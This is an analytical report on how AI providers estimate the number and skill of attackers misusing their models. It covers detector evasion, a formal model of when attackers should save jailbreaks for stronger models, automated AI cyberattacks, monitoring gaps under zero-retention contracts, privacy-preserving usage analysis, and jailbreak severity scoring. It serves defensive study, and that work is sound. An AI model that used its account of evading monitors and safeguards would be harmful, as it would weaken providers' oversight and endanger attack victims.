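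Regularly updating a classifier may not protect it from attackers who adapt to it. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed malware detectors over three years and found that keeping up with ordinary changes in software and resisting deliberate evasion were largely separate problems. None of the earlier strategies it tested improved both. A provider whose classifier does well on last month's traffic therefore still has to test it against people who are trying to evade it.

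Some attackers have already automated their response to detection. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Those products protect victims' computers, so the case shows how quickly a capable group can adapt, but not whether it could evade an AI provider's safeguards in the same way.

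### Attackers who save their best jailbreaks

An attacker can also respond to defences by waiting. The 2026 blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that someone with a strong jailbreak may save it for a more capable model, because using it now makes the provider more likely to find and block it.

The post describes this choice with a simple model. Suppose the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every h months. After a delay of D months, that chance is

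2^(−D/h).

Suppose also that AI capabilities double every t months, and that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. A working jailbreak is then worth

1 + D/t

times its present value. The expected value of waiting is the product of the two:

U(D) = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t).

To find the best delay, differentiate U and set the result equal to zero:

1/t − (ln 2 / h) × (1 + D/t) = 0,

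which gives

D = h / ln 2 − t.

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. Waiting therefore pays only when h is greater than t × ln 2.

The post takes t to be about 4.3 months, from estimates by the evaluation organisation METR of how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, mostly for software tasks. With that figure, the results are:

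| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 0.7 months | 1.02 |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 1.34 |
| 12 months | 13.7 months | 2.18 |

If the jailbreak has a half-life of six months, the attacker should wait about five months. By then it has a 56% chance of still working and is worth 2.4 times as much if it does.

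The 34% gain from waiting is small enough that minor changes to the assumptions can remove it. The model assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak only once, now or later, but an attacker might manage both. If a jailbreak has at least a one-in-four chance of going unnoticed the first time, using it now and again in five months is worth more than waiting. For an impatient attacker who values money 10% less for each month of delay, the best wait falls from five months to about one.

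The assumption about value matters even more. If the value of a jailbreak doubled every 3.6 months instead of rising by a fixed amount, someone whose jailbreak had a half-life of six months would do best to wait indefinitely. If the value stopped rising, waiting would be pointless. A scammer who needs fluent emails already has a good enough AI model, while someone looking for new software flaws could gain a lot from a better one. This model of waiting therefore fits advanced attackers better than common criminals.

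Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack and found that prompts that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce the model's abilities more than other prompts did. Getting past a stronger safeguard therefore does not necessarily make the model's answers worse, which gives some support to the idea that a saved jailbreak becomes more valuable.

Nobody has published a good estimate of a jailbreak's half-life. The post notes that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years, but this is a poor guide to jailbreaks. A software company usually can't see an attacker using a flaw on someone else's computer, and its customers have to install the fix. An AI provider receives every prompt sent to its hosted models and can update its safeguards for everyone at once. The half-life may also fall suddenly when a new model comes out, which is when the attacker was planning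 to use the jailbreak.

The post doesn't offer direct evidence that attackers are saving jailbreaks. A provider could look for such evidence by testing each newly discovered jailbreak on its older models. If jailbreaks that first appear after a major release often work on models from a year earlier, attackers may have been holding them back, or may have only just discovered them. If attackers do wait, they will look weaker than they are in logs from the months before a release, and the surge afterwards will look like the arrival of new attackers.

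### What Google observed in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports regularly on how attackers use AI, so its accounts can be compared over time. Its September 2026 report described a suspected criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. An alleged Chinese espionage group had tried to build one with Gemini, but Google disabled the group's accounts and other resources before it got further.

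Ten weeks later, Google had found an attack that its analysts believe was the first in which no human took part at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system behind it, in which several AI agents compared software before and after security updates, worked out what each update had repaired, and attacked computers that didn't have it yet.

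This is good evidence that methods are changing, but it gives only a latest date for the change. Google's evidence included code and victim data on one of the operation's servers. Other groups may have run similar attacks earlier and left less behind. Google also found that these systems sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces in victims' networks. Automated attacks may therefore be easier to find than manual ones, which would make their share of known attacks higher than their share of all attacks.

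Google's reports also show that attackers often leave a provider only partly. A suspected Chinese group ran open-weight models inside its victims' cloud systems, where no AI provider could monitor its prompts. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google saying the group was still researching how to use open models locally. But the Russian-speaking hackers combined local models with leading commercial ones, so a provider might have seen only part of their work.

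Other attackers who seem to have left may still be using the model through another service. In February, Google reported that underground services such as Xanthorox claim to run their own models but rely on jailbroken commercial ones. A criminal who switches to such a service disappears from the provider's log as a customer, but their requests may still arrive through the service's accounts. The provider would then count one fewer attacker, even though the same requests were now adding to the traffic from one of those accounts.

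Underground prices for stolen AI accounts offer some evidence that doesn't depend on a provider's detectors. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the average price more than doubled in 2026. Google found a sharp rise in demand, which could mean more attackers or the same attackers wanting more accounts. Prices can also rise when providers make accounts scarcer by closing them. Sales figures would help distinguish these causes, since rising sales at higher prices would probably mean that demand has grown, while falling sales would suggest a shortage.

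### How acting on an estimate changes the attackers

Providers use what they learn about attackers to improve their defences. After the study of 832 accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers and other detectors to catch the behaviour it had associated with high risk scores. If the updates work, the next study will contain more high-risk accounts even if the attackers haven't changed. Attackers can also read the study. Anthropic named lateral movement as the strongest marker of a high-risk actor, so careful attackers may stop using the model for it. The marker would then mostly identify careless attackers.

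Take the invented provider with 120 skilled operators, of whom it catches 5%, or six. It introduces a detector aimed at their usual method, and they respond in different ways:

| Response | Operators | Detection probability | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Change method | 30 | 2% | 0.6 |
| Leave for another model | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Ninety skilled operators are still using the provider's model, and the log now contains about 13 of them. If the provider still assumes that it catches 5% of them, it estimates about 250 and reports that their number has doubled. If it tests the new detector with planted accounts that use the old method, it measures a detection probability of 20% and estimates 63.

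The provider can reduce this error by letting testers adapt too. Testers need time to change their methods, and they need to know what attackers could have learned about the new detector from published reports or blocked requests. Some testers should keep using their old methods, because some attackers will not adapt. The provider still has to estimate how many attackers adapt and how many do not.

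A provider can also run a detector silently for a few weeks, recording what it finds without blocking anything. Attackers then have no sign that anything has changed, so any sudden increase in the log probably comes from better detection. If the number of detected attacks falls after the detector starts blocking requests, that is evidence of how attackers responded. During the silent period, however, the provider lets through attacks it could have stopped, which would be hard to justify for the most serious harms.

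### Keeping an estimate up to date

An estimate should include the period it covers, the models available at the time and the version of each detector, because a change in any of these can alter the log.

When a provider replaces a detector, it can run both versions on the same traffic for a month. If the old one flags 200 accounts of one type and the new one flags 300, the analyst can multiply earlier counts of that type by 1.5 to make them comparable. Each type needs its own factor, since a new detector rarely improves equally on all types. The method doesn't work for attacks that didn't exist in the earlier period.

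Older data can still be useful, especially for rare types, but should count for less. One option is to halve the weight of data for every six months of age. If the two half-years in Guru and colleagues' study had equal numbers of accounts, this would give a higher-risk share of

(0.5 × 33.5% + 1 × 56.1%) / 1.5 = 48.6%.

The weighted figure is less sensitive to chance than the latest figure alone, but it is too low if the rise was real and has continued. It therefore suits types whose numbers go up and down better than those with a clear trend.

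The range around an estimate should also widen with age. With 400 planted accounts, the invented provider put the number of skilled operators between about 80 and 195. If the true number typically changes by about 15% a month, in either direction, that range would grow to roughly 55 to 290 after six months. The provider can base the monthly figure on how much its past estimates changed, after allowing for chance and changes in detection.

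A yearly estimate is probably too infrequent, given that Google's account of autonomous attacks changed in ten weeks. Providers also have reason to make a new estimate after releasing a model, changing a detector or banning a large group. In the first week after a release, curious users may be testing the new model and attackers may be trying jailbreaks they had saved. An estimate from that week could greatly overstate the usual number of attackers, so the provider should repeat it a month or two later.

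## What privacy limits let a provider keep, count and share

A provider can correct an old estimate only with records it still has. Providers usually keep flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones, and for some business customers they store almost nothing.

### How long conversations last

The consumer terms are in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini*. The terms for businesses that send requests through an API are in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and OpenAI's developer documentation.

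| Service and date of terms | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, July 2026 | Until 30 days after the user deletes them; up to five years without identifying details if the user allows training | Text for up to two years, safety scores for up to seven |
| Claude API, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | The same |
| ChatGPT, November 2026 | Until 30 days after the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
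| OpenAI API, November 2026 | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Gemini apps, undated; review terms from March 2025 | 18 months by default | Up to three years if a human reviewer has read them |

These terms change often. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced the five-year option in August 2025. By December 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* stated that the company did not keep API conversations by default, except those with its most capable models. Courts can also override the terms. In 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

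The companies also differ in who may read what they keep. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations with those models, for example after an automated flag, and can't alter the log of what they opened. Google's July 2026 terms allow human review by its own staff and by its service providers' staff.

Short retention makes it harder to check a trend by running a new detector on old traffic. After six months, the only API conversations left are those the old detector flagged. The new detector can show which of those flags were mistakes, but it can't find the attackers the old one missed. The provider can prepare by auditing a random sample of users each month and keeping the reviewers' labels after it deletes the text.

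The records that last longest aren't always useful for counting people. Under its 2025 terms, Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, and Anthropic de-identifies the training data it keeps for five years. An analyst can use these records to study what people asked, but not to tell whether two conversations came from the same actor. A safety score kept for seven years shows that a classifier flagged the content, but not what the user wanted.

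### What zero retention removes from view

Under a zero data retention contract, a provider doesn't store a business customer's conversations, with some exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results from its safety classifiers, and it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it has to report under US law.

The contracts therefore mainly remove conversations that no classifier flagged. Without those conversations, an investigator can't see the context around a flag or spot requests that look suspicious only when read together, and random audits are impossible.

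Anthropic tried to close this gap on June 9, 2026, by requiring 30 days' retention for what it calls Covered Models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them. In August, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic followed on September 1 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and opened a public beta in November. Until that system is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

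Both systems let software examine a customer's past conversations without showing them to the provider's staff. They can work with data in customer-controlled storage. When OpenAI's system finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. Anthropic's system sends its alerts to the customer's security team. These alerts contain no prompts or answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

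This should protect customers better than checking one request at a time, but it gives an analyst much less information, since nobody can judge an actor's goal or skill from a category and a severity. Customers may also judge their own cases poorly. A bank has good reason to investigate a thief who is using its API key, but if the customer is the attacker, the attacker learns from the alert what the system detected.

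For severe risks, OpenAI can go further and withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models, then keep and read the conversations its classifiers flag. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, so a customer who is misusing the models could stop before OpenAI starts keeping records.

Changes in these contracts can also be mistaken for changes in the number of attackers. If 30 of the invented provider's 120 skilled operators work through zero-retention accounts, and it catches 2% of those 30 and 6% of the rest, its log contains six operators on average, as before. If another 30 move to zero-retention accounts, the average falls to 4.8. An analyst who still assumed an overall detection probability of 5% would report that the number of skilled operators had dropped from 120 to 96. Estimating the two groups separately avoids this error, but the provider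 would need planted accounts in both.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for stated purposes, use no more than those purposes require, and keep data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It doesn't set that limit in days.

The company also needs a lawful ground for processing data. For preventing abuse, the most likely one is "legitimate interests", which applies if the interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The first condition is usually easy to meet, because the regulation's preamble names fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also lists preventing fraud and abuse among its reasons for processing data.

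Necessity is harder to show. If a provider can estimate who its attackers are nearly as well from a labelled monthly sample as from two years of all users' conversations, it can't easily argue that it needs the full record for this purpose. Investigating a suspected espionage group is a different purpose, and may justify keeping that group's conversations for years.

The GDPR generally lets a company reuse data for statistics, even if it collected the data for something else, provided it uses safeguards such as replacing names with codes. The preamble says nobody should use the results to make decisions about a particular person. That restriction is compatible with a population estimate but complicates random audits, because a reviewer who finds an attacker will want to ban them. The provider would probably have to justify the audit as a security measure from the start.

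Records of suspected crimes raise a further problem because the GDPR restricts how private companies handle data about criminal offences, and national laws differ on when they may handle it. A label such as "flagged for review" is therefore safer than "fraudster", and more accurate when nobody has investigated the case.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024). It works in five steps:

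1. A Claude model summarises each conversation and records features such as its language. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and an algorithm groups them into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
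5. Claude audits the descriptions and removes any that might identify someone.

In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. In privacy tests, identifying information became rarer at each stage, and the researchers could detect none in the final clusters.

The accuracy test is good evidence that Clio can describe common uses, but weak evidence that it can describe rare ones, since a 6% error rate would misplace 60,000 of a million conversations. The privacy result depends on models recognising private information, so "none detected" doesn't guarantee that none was there.

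Anthropic used Clio to find and remove a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although none of their prompts broke the rules individually. To remove the network, the company had to trace a cluster of conversations back to the accounts, so Clio is less private when used for enforcement than when used for published statistics.

*Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, adds a formal guarantee called differential privacy. A calculation is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy and usually requires more random noise.

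Urania groups conversations with a differentially private method, then counts keywords in each group and adds noise to the counts. A model writes each group's description from the common keywords, without access to the conversations. The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model detecting every name. However, stronger privacy tends to produce coarser topics.

### Why rare attackers disappear

Suppose Clio had a minimum cluster size of 25 accounts (an invented figure). The six skilled operators in the provider's log could not form a cluster on their own. All 120 accounts could, but only if the system grouped at least 25 of them together. If they were spread evenly over ten methods, each group would have 12 accounts, and the system would discard it or absorb it into a larger cluster such as "managing company networks".

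The threshold can also fail in the other direction, because a proxy network with 400 accounts passes easily even though a single company may run it. A rule meant to stop the provider from describing one person has to count actors rather than accounts, so it depends on linking accounts correctly.

Differential privacy causes a similar problem. For a count to which each person adds at most one, the standard method adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε.

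| ε | Standard deviation | 95% range for a true count of 6 | 95% range for a true count of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | −24 to 36 | 870 to 930 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3 to 9 | 897 to 903 |

At ε = 0.1, the noise hardly changes the count of 900 curious testers but overwhelms the count of six skilled operators, which has a 27% chance of being published as a number below zero. At ε = 1, dividing the noisy count by the 5% detection probability gives an estimate of 60 to 180 operators. Chance variation in such a small count already gives a wider range of 45 to 260, so the added noise is no longer the main source of error.

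The provider could publish one five-year count instead. With about 60 logged operators, the 95% range at ε = 0.1 would be 30 to 90, but the count would not show changes within those years. Publishing every month weakens the privacy guarantee because the privacy losses add up. Twelve monthly counts at ε = 0.1 give the same overall guarantee as one count at ε = 1.2.

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from a result, so a provider can give its investigators exact counts and add noise only to what it publishes. The noise protects people flagged by mistake as well as attackers. A published count of six may include one such person, and without noise, a journalist who already knew about the other five could work out that this person was counted too.

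### Sharing with other companies and governments

Providers mostly share evidence about particular operations. They exchange indicators directly and also work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A description of a jailbreak usually contains no personal data, so it is much easier to share than a list of the people who used the jailbreak.

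US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. OpenAI also says it may refer imminent threats of serious violence to law enforcement. These reports and referrals help with individual cases, but they don't produce a count of attackers across the industry.

Two providers could estimate the total number of attackers without exchanging their full lists. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let them learn how many identifiers they have in common, and nothing else about each other's users. They could then apply the capture-recapture formula to that overlap. In the earlier example, lists of 400 and 150 actors had 30 in common, which implied a total of 2,000. If the providers added noise to the overlap at ε = 1, the 95% range from that noise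 alone would be about 1,820 to 2,220. At ε = 0.1, the 95% range for the overlap would be about 0 to 60, so the estimate would have no upper limit.

The total will be too high if actors register with a different email address at each company, because they won't appear in the overlap.

Outside researchers usually get summaries. For example, readers of Guru and colleagues' study can compare techniques across its 832 accounts but can't check whether two accounts belonged to one person. Public collections such as WildChat contain full conversations from people who agreed to publication, along with scrambled network addresses that let researchers link some of the conversations. However, criminals have good reason to avoid doing serious work on a service that publishes their conversations.

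The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms and search engines. This right covers an AI service only if the European Commission has designated it as one of these. A more practical option for most providers would be to run researchers' analysis code on the protected records and release only checked totals. Researchers could then test how much an estimate depends on the provider's linking rule.

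### Longer records and innocent users

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so a provider has to store data long enough to compare them. Elsewhere it gives the example of a jailbreak that sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Some influence operations return months after a ban, which is a reason to keep some records much longer than 30 days. Monitoring also benefits innocent people, as Anthropic says it is difficult to detect when business customers' credentials have been stolen without checking their traffic for abnormal behaviour.

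Keeping flagged users' data mostly affects people who did nothing wrong. The hypothetical classifier from the discussion of goals flagged 3,000 of a million users, about 2,000 of them innocent. If it flagged as many new people every six months and the provider kept their conversations for two years, the provider would hold conversations from about 8,000 innocent users and 4,000 intruders. If it kept safety scores for seven years, it would have records on about 28,000 innocent people.

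Some professions would be overrepresented in the archive. In another example, the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of security professionals and 0.1% of everyone else, so a security professional was 100 times as likely to have conversations stored there. Security professionals' conversations may also describe weaknesses their clients haven't fixed. If a journalist is wrongly flagged, anyone who obtains the conversations through a court order or a break-in may be able to identify a confidential source.

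Linking accounts more closely does further harm when it treats two strangers as one person, because a ban on one could then make the other lose their account. The innocent person may not know why, and the provider may be unable to explain without revealing something about the stranger.

Keeping conversations from reviewers protects users' privacy but makes such mistakes harder to correct. Under OpenAI's system, a business customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant conversations. An employee whose company controls the logs may not have that choice. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and secure hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals among the unsolved challenges.

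A provider could avoid much of the harm to innocent users' privacy without losing much evidence. Once a reviewer clears a flagged conversation, the provider could delete the text and record only that a false alarm occurred, along with the classifier's version and the broad type of user. The analyst needs that record to measure specificity. Flags that nobody has reviewed could expire after a few months, while confirmed cases stay for two years. The provider would lose some attackers whom a later investigation might have recognised, so it should first review a random sample of the expiring flags to estimate how many.

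## Using the estimate to choose defences

Suppose the invented provider can afford only one of two new defences, which cost the same, and uses its estimate of who its attackers are to choose between them. Defence A would catch more routine criminals, and defence B would catch more skilled operators. One unit of harm is what an average criminal does in six months if the provider doesn't catch them. An uncaught skilled operator does 50 units of harm, and a curious tester does none.

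| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in detection probability | Criminals: 30% to 60% | Skilled operators: 5% to 15% |
| Harm prevented, using log counts | 270 × 0.3 × 1 = 81 | 6 × 0.1 × 50 = 30 |
| Harm prevented, using corrected counts | 900 × 0.3 × 1 = 270 | 120 × 0.1 × 50 = 600 |

An analyst who used the raw log would choose A, which seems to prevent nearly three times as much harm as B. With the corrected counts, B prevents more than twice as much as A. The ranking reverses because the correction roughly triples the number of criminals but multiplies the number of skilled operators by 20.

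Judging defences by the number of bans would lead to an even worse choice. Raising the detection of curious testers from 60% to 90% would add 450 people to the log, compared with 270 for A and 12 for B, but would prevent no harm.

### How sure the provider has to be

The case for B depends on the number of skilled operators, which the provider estimated from six log entries and a detection probability of 5%. If the true probability is d, there are 6/d operators, and B prevents

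(6 / d) × 0.1 × 50 = 30 / d

units of harm. That equals the 270 units that A prevents when d is about 11%. The provider can't rule this out, because its test with 40 planted accounts put d anywhere between 0.6% and 17%.

Under such uncertainty, the provider can choose the defence with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the extra harm that the other defence would have prevented.

| True value of d | Skilled operators | A prevents | B prevents | Regret from choosing A | Regret from choosing B |
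|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 36 | 270 | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| 5% | 120 | 270 | 600 | 330 | 0 |
| 0.6% | 980 | 270 | 4,900 | 4,630 | 0 |

The worst-case regret is 4,630 for A and 90 for B, so a provider following this rule would choose B. However, the regret from choosing B can never exceed 270 units, because A prevents that amount whatever d is, while the regret from choosing A grows without limit as d approaches zero. The rule therefore tends to favour defences against whichever attackers the provider is worst at catching, even if a very low d is unlikely.

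The provider can check the result by weighting each possible value of d by its probability. If it considered every value equally likely before the test, catching two of the 40 planted accounts leaves about a 15% chance that d is above 11% and A is better. On average, choosing B would lead to only about 8 more units of harm than always choosing the better defence. The provider would therefore gain little by running hundreds more planted accounts to make this decision.

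The harm figures probably deserve more attention. With 120 operators, B is better only if each operator does at least 22.5 times as much harm as a criminal, and planted accounts can't measure that ratio.

Attackers' reactions could also change the ranking. Suppose the 120 operators respond to B as they did to the new detector in the earlier example: half carry on, a quarter switch to a method with a 2% detection probability, and a quarter leave for another company's model. If those who leave do as much harm there, and that company also catches 5% of them, B prevents 255 units, slightly less than A. If those who leave stop attacking altogether, B prevents 1,680 units, but the provider's own log would look the same in both cases.

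### How much effort attackers will put up with

Some defences slow misuse instead of catching the people responsible. Their value depends on how much effort attackers are willing to put in, which is the central question in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In this one, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a certain amount of expected harm per year. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

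The developer estimates the risk in three steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Red-teamers try to get the answers, and the developer records how long each person takes to evade the safeguards. It then adds the time that bans would have cost. The result is the cost of evasion.
2. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time, both without the assistant and with an unguarded version of it. The developer uses the cost of evasion to work out how much more slowly novices would progress with the guarded version.
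3. Experts estimate how long novices would be willing to keep trying, which the paper calls the willingness-to-pay distribution.

The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of succeeding within time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices will spend. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it.

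Suppose a novice can use three answers a day, but must first spend two days evading safeguards to get each set of three. The novice would get 90 useful answers from an unguarded assistant in 30 days, but would need 90 days to get as many from a guarded one. These figures are invented.

| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | With unguarded assistant | With guarded assistant |
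|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.2% | 10% | 1% |
| 9 months | 5% | 2% | 30% | 10% |
| Average attempt | | 0.15% | 4.7% | 0.75% |

With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the unguarded assistant adds $455 million of expected harm a year and the guarded one adds $60 million. If 10% rather than 5% of novices would persist for nine months, and 65% rather than 70% would stop after one month, the guarded assistant adds $100 million. A developer with a limit of $80 million would release the guarded assistant under the first set of percentages but not the second, although the red team's results are the same.

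Clymer and colleagues rely on a survey of experts for this distribution, and call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A provider could replace some of the guesswork with logged data on how long people keep trying after a model blocks them. To use this data, an analyst has to separate people who gave up from people the provider stopped.

Imagine that 100 actors start in the same month. By the end of it, 50 have given up and the provider bans another 30. Of the 20 who continue, ten give up in the second month. Only ten of the original 100 are still active, but 30 of the other 90 were banned and may not have lost interest. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates how many would have persisted if nobody had been banned. Half gave up in the first month and half of the remaining group gave up in the second, so the estimate is about 25%.

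The method assumes that the banned actors would have behaved like the others. They may have been more persistent, since people who try more often are more likely to be banned. Linking errors also make returning actors look like people who gave up. For attempts at large-scale harm, a log would probably contain too few people to estimate the most persistent 5%, who account for two-thirds of the successes with the guarded assistant in the example. The experts' judgement would therefore still matter most for these attempts.

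Evading the safeguards can also become easier after release, because many more people are looking for jailbreaks. Someone who finds one for fun may share it with novices who couldn't have found it themselves. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working, lets it search for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets, and updates the risk estimate as results come in. If the forecast exceeds the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

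Clymer and colleagues tested that deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month deadline was short enough. But they assumed the jailbreak wouldn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. They also acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a novice could cause large-scale harm within days.

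*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the cost of evasion in money instead of time. It reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four real models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, about 1% of the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice. This difference limits what the more secure providers can learn from their logs, because a person who gives up on Fable 5 after an afternoon may be willing to spend months on an attack but have found a model that is cheaper to jailbreak.

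### Counting attackers in a risk model

Murray and colleagues applied similar reasoning to more familiar crimes in the nine cyber risk models they published in December 2025. The models come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and each multiplies the number of actors by the attempts each actor makes per year, the chance of success and the harm per success.

The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Those in between are data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. An attacker has to complete every necessary step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one.

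The researchers had to approach 43 cybersecurity experts to recruit their panel of nine, who considered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They repeated this for several levels of AI capability, which made 50 sets of estimates per person. For the other scenarios, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

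The human experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of actors, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to ransomware. Newcomers usually have to join an established group, and one group, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that AI would let newcomers work alone using old ransomware code, especially in places with weak law enforcement. Sceptics replied that extortionists need a reputation for carrying out their threats.

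Because the model multiplies its factors, this disagreement directly affects the total. The scenario starts with about 200 actors. If one expert thought AI would raise that number to 220 and another thought 1,000 (invented figures), their estimates of total harm would differ by a factor of about 4.5, even if they agreed on everything else.

A provider's records could help settle the argument. If the provider caught more and more ransomware actors with no sign of belonging to a group, the experts who expected independent newcomers would probably be right. However, a provider can't simply put its own corrected count into the formula, because Murray and colleagues count everyone who carries out a type of attack, including people who never use AI or who use a different company's model.

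Their models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A provider could estimate that chance from its red team's success rate, after reweighting the testers to resemble real attackers.

The researchers found that the best AI of 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that no single factor explained most of the increase across all of them. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and AI models have since become much more capable, so the structure of the risk models may be more useful than the totals. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that such risk models can show which uncertainties are largest and which step in an attack a defence should target.

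*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to ask how much expected harm should trigger stronger safeguards. It puts the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide at about $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. Basing a threshold only on reported losses would repeat the mistake of choosing defence A from the raw log.

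Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor that depends on how a company releases its model, with a lower factor for vetted users than for the general public. The right value depends on which attackers the vetting keeps out. They had no data on that, so they chose illustrative values. They concluded that there was too little evidence to propose a threshold for biological weapons.

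### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Providers also have to decide which newly reported jailbreaks to fix first, and outside testers often disagree with their choices. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the problems.

In July 2026 Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to develop it. A jailbreak receives points on four axes, and the total determines its level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

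| Axis | What it measures | What a scorer has to believe about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Which tools and skills they already have |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | Very little, since testers can measure this |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and AI skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | How many of them have that skill |
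| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak | How many are searching, and how well |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be. Otherwise, the company can raise the calculated level but never lower it. It might raise it if a jailbreak had no quick fix, or had already exposed a serious flaw in widely used software.

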